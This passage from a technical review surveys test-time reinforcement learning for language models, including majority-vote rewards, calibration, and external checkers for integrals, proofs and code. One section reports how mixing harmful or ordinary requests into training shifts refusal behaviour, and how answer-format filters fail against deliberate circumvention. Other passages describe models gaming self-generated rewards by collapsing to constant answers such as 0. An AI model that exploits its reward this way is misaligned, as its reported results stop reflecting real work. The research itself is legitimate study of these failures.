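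With this record, Qwen3-4B's ECE on AIME 2024 fell to 6.5 points, and its accuracy rose from 20.4% to 28.3%. On four sets of factual questions, its ECE fell from 79–91 points to 8–37 points. The method still depends on vote shares reflecting correctness well. Zhang and colleagues prove that using vote shares changes the calibration objective by at most twice the average difference between an answer's vote share and its true chance of being correct. If the untrained model gives the same wrong answer in 90% of its rollouts, this difference is large, and TTCL will teach the model to state 90% confidence in that wrong answer.

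### Stronger agreement with lower accuracy

Agreement can be a misleading signal even when the training data are correct. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (Jukić and Titov, 2026) studies self-distillation, in which a model gets only the problem, while a second copy, the teacher, also gets a solution with a verified answer. Training moves the model's next-token predictions towards the teacher's, without using a reward. Because the teacher has the solution, it can be certain of a step that the model cannot infer from the problem alone.

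They compared ways of measuring the distance between the two sets of predictions. With forward KL, a standard choice, Qwen3-8B rose from 61.4% to 84.1% on held-out problems from the training collection, but fell from 51.9% to 43.8% on average across four other sets of competition problems.

To study agreement on the other problems, Jukić and Titov drew 16 samples for each and compared the majority answer's share of the samples with its accuracy. Under forward KL, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 0.53 to 0.43 as agreement increased beyond 60%. They call a wrong majority answer a false consensus when at least 75% of the samples agree on it. Among problems with a wrong majority, false consensus was most common under forward KL.

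With GeoSD, the paper's own method, accuracy over the same range of agreement rose from 0.60 to 0.89. GeoSD gives the teacher less influence over tokens to which the model assigns a low probability. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the model gives it 0.01. Forward KL weights the push towards this token by 0.9, whereas GeoSD weights it by √(0.9 × 0.01), or about 0.09, apart from a constant factor. A further penalty keeps the model's predictions close to those of a recent checkpoint. The two results suggest that the reliability of agreement depends on how the model was trained, so a check on the original model may not hold for the adapted one.

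### Refusals

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) tested whether TTRL affects refusals of harmful requests in five small Qwen and Llama models. They trained the models on AMC problems and used three public collections of harmful requests. Another language model judged how many requests drew a harmful response.

Training on mathematics alone changed the rate of harmful responses by six percentage points or less in 14 of 15 combinations of model and collection. In the remaining case, Llama-3.2-3B's rate on one collection fell from 35% to 5%.

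They then mixed harmful requests into the training questions, with 6 requests for every 10 AMC problems. They trained for 350 steps instead of 250 to give the model the same amount of practice on mathematics. The table shows the results for one collection. The AMC column gives accuracy before training, after ordinary TTRL, and after TTRL with the harmful requests mixed in.

| Model | Harmful responses, before → after | AMC accuracy |
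|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27% → 5% | 8.0 / 14.8 / 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22% → 10% | 24.0 / 37.7 / 35.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9% → 2% | 6.2 / 10.8 / 6.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5% → 1% | 22.0 / 31.5 / 18.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1% → 1% | 6.5 / 14.0 / 9.0 |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL strengthens whichever behaviour is dominant. Models that began by refusing most requests almost always refused more often after training. The evidence is weaker for models that began by complying with most requests. Of the three such cases, only Qwen2.5-1.5B became more harmful, with compliance rising from 82% to 94%. Compliance barely changed for Llama-3-8B, from 90% to 88%, and fell from 74% to zero for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

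The way the program extracts answers may explain this asymmetry. TTRL counts final answers, and in this study the program took the last token of each response as its answer. Refusals tend to end in the same stock phrases, so they vote together, while harmful responses end in many different ways and split their vote. If 17 of 64 responses to a request were refusals with the same ending, they could win against 47 harmful responses with different endings. Khattar and colleagues give this as the reason refusals grew more strongly than compliance, and it could also account for the model that went from 74% to zero. The increase in refusals would then be a poor basis for safety, because it would depend on how the program extracts answers.

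In all 15 combinations, mathematics accuracy ended lower than after ordinary TTRL. In eight of them it also ended below the untrained model's, though sometimes only slightly. In the training logs, models reused stock phrases whatever the problem. Llama-3.2-1B, for instance, often called a problem a classic and answered 0. The runs had no KL penalty, and the extra 100 steps may have contributed to the decline.

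When Khattar and colleagues instead mixed in 50 ordinary, harmless instructions, all five models gave more harmful responses on the collection in the table. Llama-3.2-3B's rate of harmful responses rose from 4% to 20%, and its AMC accuracy was 16.9%. The researchers suggest that rewarding a model for following instructions makes it more willing to follow any instruction, but they don't test this separately.

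In one test, a simple filter that gave no reward unless the majority answer was a number stopped harmful requests from affecting Qwen2.5-0.5B's refusals or its gains in mathematics. The study concludes that such filters aren't enough against someone who tries to get around them. The engineer's forty competition problems pose little of this risk, but a service that adapts to whatever its users send would be fully exposed to it.

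### Writing without a single right answer

A certainty reward can be used for essays as well as short answers, which is one reason Prabhudesai and colleagues consider entropy more general than a majority vote. But Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, found that rewarding certainty in writing favours obvious output, which they call triviality bias.

When the reward for each token is its log-probability under a fixed scoring model, the average reward is linear in the adapted model's probabilities. The adapted model therefore maximizes it by always choosing the token with the highest probability under the scoring model. For example, three words might continue a story equally well but have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 under the scoring model. Using them in these proportions gives an average reward of −1.09, while always choosing the first gives −0.92.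 In mathematics, always choosing the most likely token may do no harm if the most likely step is correct. In a story, it removes two good continuations, and over a whole text the result is formulaic.

Their correction uses a general model, π_b, and a specialist, π_s, which is the same model after fine-tuning on good writing. The reward for a token is

r = log π_s + k · (1 − π_s)^λ · log(π_s / π_b)

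The last factor is positive for words that fine-tuning made more likely, so it identifies what distinguishes good writing from ordinary text. The factor before it approaches zero as the specialist becomes certain, so predictable words get almost no bonus. The settings k and λ control the size of the bonus and how quickly it fades.

With both set to 1, a word to which both models give a probability of 0.9 receives a reward of −0.11. A word whose probability fine-tuning raised from 0.05 to 0.3 receives −1.20 from its log-probability and a bonus of 0.7 × ln 6, or 1.25. With the bonus, its total is about +0.05, which is higher than the predictable word's reward. The reward for a whole text is the average over its tokens, and each GRPO group also includes a reference text from the training data.

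Wang and colleagues tested the method on nine sets of writing tasks. On a benchmark of long texts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 74.7 at first and 83.1 after fine-tuning. Using plain log-probability as the reward raised this to 84.5, and the corrected reward raised it to 86.3. On literature and arts, the four scores were 54.0, 63.1, 64.6 and 67.8, in the same order. The corrected reward beat the plain one on all nine sets, by 0.1 to 3.2 points. The plain reward also beat fine-tuning on eight of the nine, so triviality bias limited the gains more than it reversed them.

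A separate analysis shows more directly which sentences each reward favours. Three language models picked out the best sentences in 10,000 texts. On average, these scored slightly lower than ordinary sentences under plain log-probability (−1.11 compared with −1.08) but higher under the corrected reward (−0.80 compared with −0.93). When Wang and colleagues selected the same number of top-scoring sentences from each text, the selection included 20.7% of the best sentences under plain log-probability and 35.8% under the corrected reward.

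The specialist was trained on thousands of good texts, and each update includes a reference text, although the paper describes the method as working without external supervision. Fine-tuning on those texts produced most of the improvement. Using the bonus alone lowered the long-text score to 76.2, so it can't replace confidence. Language models did the scoring and may share some of the trained model's biases, so the results don't establish that human readers would prefer the corrected writing.

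## Corrections that use only the model's own outputs

Some researchers have tried to improve agreement rewards without adding reference answers or external checkers. They weight the votes, take the label from a different vote, or reward variety. Any of these changes may reduce the vote's sampling error, but getting the right label is harder when the model's most probable answer is wrong.

Suppose 45 of 64 rollouts (70%) make the mistake described earlier, reading "at least 5" in one of the engineer's problems as "more than 5", and answer 12. The other 19 read the problem correctly and answer 7. TTRL gives each rollout that answered 12 an advantage of +0.65 and each that answered 7 an advantage of −1.54.

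### Weighting votes by confidence

In SCOPE, the method that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, propose, confident responses count for more. At each token, the method computes

C = −(1/k) · Σ log p(j)

over the k most probable next tokens. C is high when one token dominates, because the others then have very small probabilities. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 give 1.55, while 0.6 and 0.3 give 0.86.

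SCOPE splits each response into steps at the blank lines, averages C within each step and then averages those step averages. A short, uncertain step therefore counts as much as a long step of routine algebra. The label is the answer whose rollouts have the highest total confidence.

For the engineer's problem, the label changes to 7 only if the correct rollouts are on average about 2.4 times as confident as the wrong ones (45/19). In the two-token example, the confidence for a 90% favourite is only 1.8 times that for a 60% favourite. A model that misreads the problem may be just as certain of the later algebra, so the label would very probably stay at 12.

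SCOPE also divides the 64 responses into subgroups and gives each subgroup its own label, chosen by a weighted vote among 32 responses drawn at random, with replacement, from all 64. It tries several subgroup sizes and picks one that balances how well responses match their subgroup's label against how much the labels differ between subgroups.

This helps preserve the second most common answer when the vote is close. If the vote were 35 to 29 and all responses were equally confident, the less common answer would win more than one draw in five, and some of its rollouts would earn a reward. With a vote of 45 to 19, that answer would win outright in only about one draw in 200.

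Wang and colleagues trained each of four models separately on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500, and SCOPE beat TTRL in 15 of the 16 combinations. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 27.4% to 31.0% on AIME 2025, or about one more problem in 30, and from 68.6% to 74.1% on AMC. The paper highlights these as relative gains of 13.1% and 8.1%.

With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, label accuracy was 25.4% under TTRL and 30.7% under SCOPE. SCOPE still reached 29.6% when all 64 responses formed a single subgroup, which suggests that most of the gain came from weighting by confidence. But with a single subgroup, the model scored only 16.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 16.5% for TTRL and 22.5% for the full method. Slightly better labels were apparently not enough to raise the score much, and preserving less common answers may have mattered more.

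### A graph of rollouts

*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) also uses the similarity between solutions. It connects two rollouts only if they reach the same answer. The connection is stronger if the two texts share many short character strings and the model gave both a high average log-probability.

CoRE starts with equal weight on all 64 rollouts. It then uses replicator dynamics, a procedure from evolutionary game theory, to repeatedly move weight towards rollouts with strong connections to other heavily weighted rollouts. The answer with the most weight at the end becomes the label. Rollouts with that answer receive a reward of up to 1, depending on how well they fit the winning group, and all others receive 0.

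A larger group starts with more total weight, so a smaller one needs stronger connections to overtake it. For m wrong rollouts that share an answer and n correct ones, Mehrish and Vascon show that the correct answer wins if, approximately,

c_correct / c_wrong > (m − 1)/(n − 1) · e^(−δ/τ)

Here c is the typical similarity of the texts within a group. The correct group's average log-probability per token is higher than the wrong group's by δ, and τ, set to 0.25, controls how much this difference matters.

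For the engineer's problem, (m − 1)/(n − 1) is 44/18, or 2.44. If both groups are equally confident, the correct solutions must be 2.44 times as similar to each other as the wrong ones. This is impossible under the published settings, which keep c between 0.55 and 1 and so limit the similarity ratio to about 1.8.

Confidence can make up the difference. If the solutions in both groups are equally similar, the correct answer wins once δ exceeds 0.25 · ln 2.44, or 0.22, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.90 in the correct rollouts and 0.72 in the wrong ones. If confidence is instead 0.1 higher for the misreading, the required similarity ratio rises to 3.6. Mehrish and Vascon acknowledge that the method can fail when the model is systematically overconfident in wrong answers.

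CoRE also scales each question's update by how similar the solutions in the winning group are to each other. This makes updates smaller when answers are scattered, but 45 similar solutions that share the same misreading would still score highly.

CoRE raised accuracy by an average of 21.7 points and TTRL by 20.4 across seven models tested on AMC, AIME 2024, GPQA, MATH-500 and each of its two hardest levels, with three random seeds each. CoRE did better than TTRL in 27 of the 42 combinations of model and test set, tied in two and did worse in 13.

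The largest gain over voting, 7.5 points, came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GPQA, where accuracy was 21.2% with TTRL and 28.7% with CoRE. This is weak evidence for the graph, since guessing gives 25% and a plain confidence-weighted vote reached 36.2%. Better evidence comes from the two hardest levels of MATH-500, where CoRE beat the confidence-weighted vote in 13 of 14 comparisons.

Mehrish and Vascon also looked at individual labels for 128 problems. CoRE corrected 10 wrong majority labels and replaced four correct ones with wrong answers. In most of the 10 corrections, the majority label had come from empty or repetitive responses. On one problem, five responses with empty answer boxes had outvoted two correct ones. Discarding empty answers before the vote would have been a simpler way to correct that label.

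Only one of the 10 needed the graph. Fourteen rollouts gave an angle as 35° and eight gave the correct 75°, with almost equal confidence. Under the formula, the correct solutions had to be about 1.5 times as similar to each other as the wrong ones to win. CoRE can therefore overturn a fluent wrong answer, but the wrong answer here had only 22% of the votes.

### Labels from a paraphrased question

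*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) takes the label from a different vote. In the first of its two forms, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites each question with new wording and a new setting but the same answer. The model being trained answers both versions, with eight rollouts for each, and the majority answer to each version becomes the label for the other. The trained model still provides all the votes, but the method relies on the larger model for the paraphrases.

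A paraphrase can supply information that the original vote lacks. Suppose the engineer's problem is reworded to say "5 or more", and only 40% of rollouts misread the new version. The vote on the paraphrase then gives 7, which becomes the label for the original. If the share of rollouts giving each answer to the original stays the same, each correct rollout's advantage changes from −1.54 to +1.54.

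But the vote on the original gives 12, which becomes the label for the paraphrase. The 60% of the paraphrase's rollouts that are correct then get −0.82 each, and the 40% that are wrong get +1.22. The push towards 12 on the paraphrase is about as strong as the push towards 7 on the original, so a clear paraphrase may stop the misreading from becoming more common without correcting it. If most rollouts misread both versions, both labels are wrong.

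This form of Co-rewarding also doesn't rule out collapse to a constant answer, because that answer would be the same for a question and its paraphrase. In one majority-vote run, the model correctly worked out that the answer was 142 and then put 0 in the answer box.

Training on paraphrases was stable on the MATH problems but still collapsed on DAPO-14k, the English part of DAPO. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the MATH problems may be easier to paraphrase in varied ways.

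### Labels from a slowly updated teacher

The second form of Co-rewarding uses a copy of the model, called the teacher. The teacher writes eight responses to each question, and their majority answer becomes the label for the model being trained, the student. The teacher's weights follow the student's slowly:

teacher ← α · teacher + (1 − α) · student

During training, α rises from about 0.99 to almost 1. After a 300-step run, the original model makes up a little over a fifth of the final teacher's weight, and the student's last 150 steps make up less than a quarter. A sudden change in the student late in the run would therefore have little effect on the labels.

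A slow teacher weakens the feedback from one vote to the next but doesn't correct its own errors. On the engineer's problem, the teacher starts with the same 70% rate of misreading, and the correct answer wins an eight-response vote outright about 6% of the time. TTRL would soon reduce that chance to almost nothing. A slow teacher would keep it from changing quickly, which gives training on other problems more time to correct the misreading. Until the misreading is corrected, most labels will still be 12.

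Zhang and colleagues tested both forms on Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama models. The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on DAPO-14k.

| Source of the label | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained model | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| correct answers | 86.6 | 87.2 | 61.8 | 24.6 |
| majority vote | 78.6 | 91.7 | 50.0 | 11.3 |
| paraphrases | 78.4 | 88.0 | 51.2 | 11.9 |
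| slow teacher | 80.6 | 94.0 | 54.4 | 16.4 |
| both combined | 81.6 | 92.3 | 53.8 | 17.7 |

The slow teacher did better than majority voting on all four tests, but on the three competition sets it was still 6 to 8 points behind training with correct answers.

The slow teacher's main advantage was stability. Validation accuracy collapsed with majority voting, self-certainty and entropy on both training sets, but not with the slow teacher. The slow teacher's label accuracy also rose steadily, while a frozen teacher's hardly changed. With majority voting, label accuracy rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. The 78.6% for majority voting in the table seems too high for a collapsed model, so it probably comes from an earlier checkpoint. If so, the table understates the value of stability to the engineer, who couldn't tell when to stop training.

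### Variants written by the model itself

*TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the model write new versions of a test question when the majority answer has between 12.5% and 87.5% of the rollouts. The model is given the question and that answer, and writes versions that should have the same answer. Some updates treat each version as a separate question with its own vote, while others pool the rollouts from all versions and take a single vote.

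The misread problem passes the filter with its 70% majority, so the model has to write variants whose answer is 12. A faithful paraphrase can't have that answer, so the easiest way to comply is to write "more than 5", which turns the misreading into a valid but different problem. Finished variants are checked only for length, with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

The pooled vote could help if the variants kept the original meaning and stated it more clearly. With three variants and equal numbers of rollouts from all four versions, the correct answer would need an average share of more than 57% on the variants to win a majority of the pooled vote, given its 30% share on the original.

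Bai and colleagues tested TTVS on eight models, using AIME 2024, AMC, MATH-500 and GPQA. Its average accuracy was higher than TTRL's for every model. With Qwen3-4B, TTVS reached 90.3% on MATH-500 and 36.7% on AIME, compared with 85.0% and 26.7% for TTRL. Doubling TTRL's rollouts from 32 to 64 raised its MATH-500 accuracy only to 86.9%, so the variants seem to help more than a larger vote does.

That comparison uses the same number of rollouts per update, but each variant adds updates, so TTVS may have trained for longer overall. A stricter filter, with an upper limit of 62.5%, would skip the misread problem, but it lowered accuracy on MATH-500 to 88.4%.

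### Rewarding variety

Majority voting can also narrow the range of solutions a model produces. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, responses became very short when the model trained with the majority reward and longer when it trained with correct answers. Shorter responses give the model less room to try a second approach or notice a mistake.

The effect on pass@k is less clear. Zhang and colleagues trained two models on the 83 AMC problems without answers. With majority voting, pass@64 rose from 75.9% to 85.5% for Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 86.8% to 85.5% for Qwen3-8B-Base, a loss of one problem. Training on paraphrases lowered pass@64 by two problems for each model, and the slow teacher raised it for both. These results and the larger loss in Shen and colleagues' run, described earlier, suggest that majority voting sometimes reduces the range of problems a model can solve.

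Yujun Zhou and colleagues (2025) designed EVOL-RL to prevent this narrowing. According to Wang and colleagues, it uses majority voting for stability and rewards reasoning that differs in meaning. Unlike Ding's entropy bonus, which encourages different answers to different questions, EVOL-RL encourages varied solutions to the same question.

In a simplified version of such a reward, applied to the misread problem, matching the majority earns 1 and each of the 19 correct rollouts earns a novelty bonus of 0.5 because its reasoning is less common. GRPO still gives the wrong rollouts advantages of +0.65 and the correct ones −1.54, because normalisation removes the size of the gap between two reward values. Only a bonus above 1 would reverse the signs, but it would then favour unusual wrong answers on problems where the majority is right. A smaller bonus can still distinguish between the 45 wrong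 rollouts, but that mainly preserves different ways of reaching the wrong answer, 12.

Wang and colleagues compared EVOL-RL with TTRL on Qwen3-8B, and both averaged 58.2% over four sets of problems. EVOL-RL scored nearly six points lower on AIME 2024 and one to three points higher on the other three. These scores are for single samples, so they don't show whether EVOL-RL preserved variety, which would appear mainly in pass@k. The scores also come from a team testing a competing method.

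### Training length and collapse

A higher final score doesn't show that a method prevents collapse unless the run is long enough for ordinary majority voting to fail. The table compares the main tests of each method.

| Method | Number of training questions | Training length | Did majority voting collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | 30–500 | not reported | not reported |
| CoRE | 30–500 | not reported | not reported |
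| Co-rewarding | 7,500 and 14,100 | 170–330 updates | yes, on both sets |
| TTVS | 30–500 | 10–40 episodes | not reported |

Only the Co-rewarding experiments clearly test stability. Training on DAPO-14k, with 128 questions per update, lasted nearly three passes through the dataset, and majority voting failed within that time.

SCOPE, CoRE and TTVS trained on small sets of test questions, where collapse to a constant answer is less likely anyway. CoRE reached TTRL's final accuracy in 54% to 70% fewer steps on the three model and benchmark pairs where Mehrish and Vascon compare training speed. Reaching that accuracy sooner saves computation, but it doesn't show what would happen if training continued.

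Even the slow teacher's stability may depend on the length of the run. If α followed the same schedule over 3,000 steps instead of 300, almost nothing of the original model would remain in the teacher. If the student began to fail after several hundred steps, the remaining updates could make the teacher fail too.

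## Rewards checked outside the model

When 45 of 64 rollouts misread a problem in the same way, reweighting the votes rarely helps, because every vote comes from the model that made the mistake. A test that does not depend on the votes could reject all 45 answers.

### Checking an integral without solving it

Answers to integration problems can be checked outside the model. The task is to find a function F whose derivative is a given function f. Finding F can take ingenuity, but testing a proposed F takes only arithmetic. A computer estimates the area under f between a and b by adding up thin strips, then checks that F(b) − F(a) matches it.

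Suppose a model is asked to integrate f(x) = x cos x and produces eight rollouts. Five make a sign error and answer x sin x − cos x, while three give the correct answer, x sin x + cos x. Between x = 0.95 and x = 1.05, the area under f is about 0.054. The correct answer increases by the same amount over that interval, but the majority answer increases by about 0.222, so it fails the check.

A majority vote would reward the five wrong rollouts and penalise the three correct ones. The numerical test reverses the sign of all eight advantages, and it would reward a correct answer even if only one rollout produced it.

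The two rewards also differ when all eight rollouts are wrong. A vote still rewards the most common wrong answer, while the test gives every rollout a zero, so the problem contributes nothing to the update. This avoids reinforcing an error, but the model also learns nothing from its hardest problems.

He and colleagues list other tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that a proof assistant can check in seconds, and running a program against its tests is far quicker than writing the program. They expect rewards from such checks to support longer training than intrinsic rewards, because a compiler does not become less reliable as the model changes.

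### Practising on easier integrals

In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) address all-zero rewards by having the model write easier versions of each integral and practise on those. For example, (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1) leads to x²/(x⁴ + 1), then 1/(x² + 1), then 1/x². Their program checks each answer over five intervals of length 0.1, placed at random between −10 and 10, and accepts it if the values agree to within 1% on all five.

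One experiment used integrals that Llama-3.2-3B almost never solved. Training directly on ten of them never brought its accuracy on 100 others above 3%, and accuracy fell to zero within 30 updates. Training on about 500 variants of each of the ten raised accuracy from 1% to 82%. Both runs used the same checker, so a reliable reward was not enough, and the model also needed problems it could sometimes solve.

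About 8% of the variants were practically unsolvable. The numerical check gave every attempt at these a reward of zero, so they only wasted computation. A majority vote would have given each one a label and trained the model towards that label.

The test-time stage applies the same method to a single question. Simonds and Yoshiyama also call this stage test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), but it involves no voting. The model writes about 800 variants of the question, trains on them for 100 updates with GRPO, and then attempts the original question. The program restores the old weights before the next question.

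They tested this on the 20 questions of the 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a university integration contest. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, already trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, scored 50%. Practice on 9,000 variants of questions from earlier years raised its score to 73%. With the test-time stage, the model solved three or four of the remaining questions and reached 90%. OpenAI's o1 scored 80%.

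A question counted as solved if the model answered it correctly at any point during the 100 updates, a rule that usually inflates scores. The rule is partly justified here because the checker needs only the integral, so a user without an answer key could use it to decide when to stop. But o1 had no checker and no repeated attempts, and Simonds and Yoshiyama acknowledge that the results are not strictly comparable.

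The solved questions took between 3 and 30 updates each. With a batch size of 128, a full run of 100 updates processes at least 12,800 responses for one question. The earlier practice was also necessary, since the original 7B model solved none of these extra questions when Simonds and Yoshiyama applied the test-time stage to it.

### Proofs checked in Lean

AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, uses the proof assistant Lean, a formal language for mathematics with a program that checks every step of a proof. According to He and colleagues, AlphaProof trained on millions of problems that software had translated into Lean. At test time, it trains further on variants of the target theorem, and Lean checks each attempt. A false variant has no proof, so attempts to prove it earn no reward, as with an unsolvable integral.

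Lean's check is stricter than the numerical one, which samples only a few intervals and tolerates small errors. But Lean checks only the formal statement. If a translation turned the engineer's "at least 5" into "more than 5", Lean would still accept a valid proof of the mistranslated statement.

### Training against a measured score

A program can score solutions to some problems that have no single correct answer. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on one such problem at a time to try to beat the best known solution. If the solution is itself a program, the reward might be the inverse of its running time. An invalid solution earns 0.

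Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but this task needs only one exceptional solution. Their method, TTT-Discover, therefore weights each rollout by

w = e^(βR) / average of e^(βR)

where R is its reward and β controls how strongly the best rollouts dominate. The advantage is w − 1, less a KL penalty. The program adjusts β during training, because a large value makes early training unstable and a small one makes later improvements too faint to learn from.

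Suppose the current record has a reward of 1 and four rollouts score 0, 0, 1 and 1.1. GRPO would assign an advantage of +0.90 to the third rollout and +1.09 to the fourth, hardly distinguishing a tie from a new record. With β = 10, their advantages are instead +0.08 and +1.92.

TTT-Discover also stores earlier solutions and prompts the model to improve on them, so a good solution can develop over many attempts. When choosing which solution to start from, it favours those that have led to high scores and adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

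Yuksekgonul and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and made 50 updates with 512 rollouts each. At their estimate of 16,000 generated tokens per rollout, a run produces about 410 million tokens and costs around $500. The table gives some of their results, with a dash where they list no earlier AI result.

| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | TTT-Discover |
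|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap, upper bound (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| GPU program on an A100 chip, microseconds | 4,531 | – | 2,198 |
| GPU program on an H100 chip, microseconds | 1,371 | – | 1,161 |
| AtCoder programming contest, points | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data, score | 0.64 | – | 0.71 |

These gains vary in importance. The A100 program runs twice as fast as the best human entry, while the contest score is only 65 points higher, or about 0.01%. The Erdős improvement is also small, but it tightens the known bound on a mathematical constant. It is 16 times as large as the previous AI system's improvement on the human result. Experts or the organisers reviewed the solutions.

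Collapse matters less in this setting. Rollouts get no reward for agreeing with each other, and the program keeps the best solution even if later rollouts get worse. Nobody needs the trained model once it has produced a record-setting solution.

### Checking the calculation behind each vote

The engineer's competition problems have no numerical test like the one for integrals and no score to improve, but a program can still check some of the calculations in a response. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) describes T³RL, a method that uses such checks to adjust the majority vote.

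A second language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, turns each rollout's reasoning into a short Python program. If the program outputs the rollout's answer, that rollout's vote counts five times, while other rollouts get one vote each. The answer with the highest total becomes the label, and training continues as in TTRL.

T³RL beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 15.8% with TTRL to 20.8% with T³RL on AIME 2024, from 48.9% to 50.9% on AMC, and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. The paper gives the AIME gain as 31.6%, which is relative to TTRL's score and equals 1.5 problems out of 30. Liao and colleagues took TTRL scores from the original paper where they could, so some of the gains may come from differences in setup.

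Running the code seems to matter. When the second model judged the rollouts without running any code, accuracy on AIME was 18.3%. When the trained model checked its own rollouts with code, accuracy was 16.7%.

The check is also much weaker than the numerical test for integrals. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, only 25% of the rollouts that passed were correct, and only about half of the correct rollouts passed. The checker's overall accuracy was 73%. These figures imply that about 13% of the rollouts were correct, so rejecting every rollout would have been more accurate, at about 87%. Passing is still useful evidence, because it roughly doubles the chance that a rollout is correct.

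The same figures imply that about a quarter of wrong rollouts passed. If these rates held for the engineer's misread problem, about 11 of the 45 rollouts that answered 12 would pass, and about 10 of the 19 that answered 7. The weighted vote would be 89 to 59 in favour of 12, so the label would stay wrong. The correct answer would win only if no more than about 39 of the 64 rollouts misread the problem. That is still better than a plain vote, where the limit is 31.

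A misreading may also be harder to catch than an average error. If the program copies the misreading "more than 5" from the rollout, it will confirm that 12 follows. The method is better suited to arithmetic slips, and Liao and colleagues say this is why mathematics models benefit most.

They report that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty. But the check changed the label on only 5.4% of questions from AIME, where the majority was most often wrong, compared with 10.8% on AMC and 12.9% on MATH-500. One possible reason is that the model produces so few correct rollouts on AIME that they cannot outweigh a wrong majority, even with five votes each.

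Checking takes extra computation for each rollout, but using fewer rollouts in the vote can offset this. With 64 rollouts, T³RL used 61% more tokens than TTRL, but with 16 it used 60% fewer and still reached 20.0% on AIME.

Liao and colleagues also tested a logic puzzle that allows a more direct check. Each of two people either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out which from their statements. Suppose A says "B is a liar" and B says "A and I are different". Both statements fit if A lies and B tells the truth. The second model translates the puzzle and the proposed solution into logical constraints, and a program called Z3 tests whether the constraints are consistent. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5% with this check, while majority voting lowered it to 48.6%. The constraints come from the puzzle as well as the proposed solution, which probably explains much of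 the larger gain.

### A judge trained on other questions

Shen and colleagues, whose audit found that many rewards went to wrong answers, developed TRUER, which corrects the vote with a trained judge and runs no code. The judge, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, reads a question and a proposed solution, writes a short justification and gives a score from 0 to 9.

The judge learns from questions with known answers, and the main model adapts to a separate set of questions. For MATH-500, Shen and colleagues set aside 130 questions to develop the judge and adapted the main model on the other 370. For AIME 2024, the judge trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2025. In two of the AMC experiments, it trained on 20 questions from the following year's competition, with 10 more used for calibration.

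With p as the score divided by 9, and c equal to 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, the judge's reward is

1 − 2(p − c)²

with a small deduction if the justification contradicts the score. Training emphasises solutions that were popular but wrong, or correct but unpopular. In the MATH-500 run, each correct solution from outside the majority counted about 32 times as much as a correct one from within it. Otherwise a judge could do fairly well by learning to recognise popular answers.

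The judge then stays fixed while the main model adapts. It scores one solution that gives the most common answer, and if the score is 5 or more, that answer becomes the label. Otherwise, the judge applies the same test to one solution that gives the second most common answer. If that fails too, the question has no label and produces no rewards.

On the engineer's misread problem, an outside check that rejected 12 and accepted 7 would reverse the signs of TTRL's advantages. If the check rejected both answers, it would leave the misreading unchanged, and if it accepted 12, it would reinforce the misreading, as TTRL does.

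TRUER beat TTRL in all nine configurations that Shen and colleagues tested. With Qwen3-1.7B on AMC and the larger judge, TRUER averaged 60.0% accuracy over three runs, compared with 55.4% for TTRL and 64.7% for training with the correct answers. On the 370 MATH-500 questions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less than one point, but training with the correct answers would have added little more.

The rewards changed most clearly for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AMC, using a judge trained only on MATH-500 questions. The share of rewarded responses that were wrong fell from 48.1% to 6.7%, but the share of correct responses that received no reward rose from 1.4% to 16.3%. After training, at least one of 32 samples was correct on 75% of the questions, compared with 50% after TTRL and 95% after training with the correct answers.

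An untrained judge is much less reliable than a trained one. In one test, training the judge cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 52.1% to 18.4%. On AIME 2024, adaptation reached 19.0% with an untrained 1.7B judge and 21.5% with the trained version, compared with 20.2% for TTRL. The judge added about 24% to the time per update in the MATH-500 run, not counting the time spent training it.

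TRUER therefore uses an answer key for similar questions instead of one for the test questions. The engineer could probably find enough past competition problems with answers. A fair test would compare the method with training her model directly on those problems, since the same labels could improve it without a judge.

### Letting the model check its own arithmetic

He and colleagues tested a checker that needs neither a second model nor labelled questions. In the Countdown puzzle, the solver combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, 3, 4 and 7 can make 25 as 3 × 7 + 4 or 4 × 7 − 3. A single calculation is enough to check an expression, although finding one takes some search.

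Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base were trained on 4,000 puzzles and tested on 1,000 others. The self-verification reward came from asking the model whether its own expression was valid. This was compared with an entropy-based reward and with exact scoring by a program.

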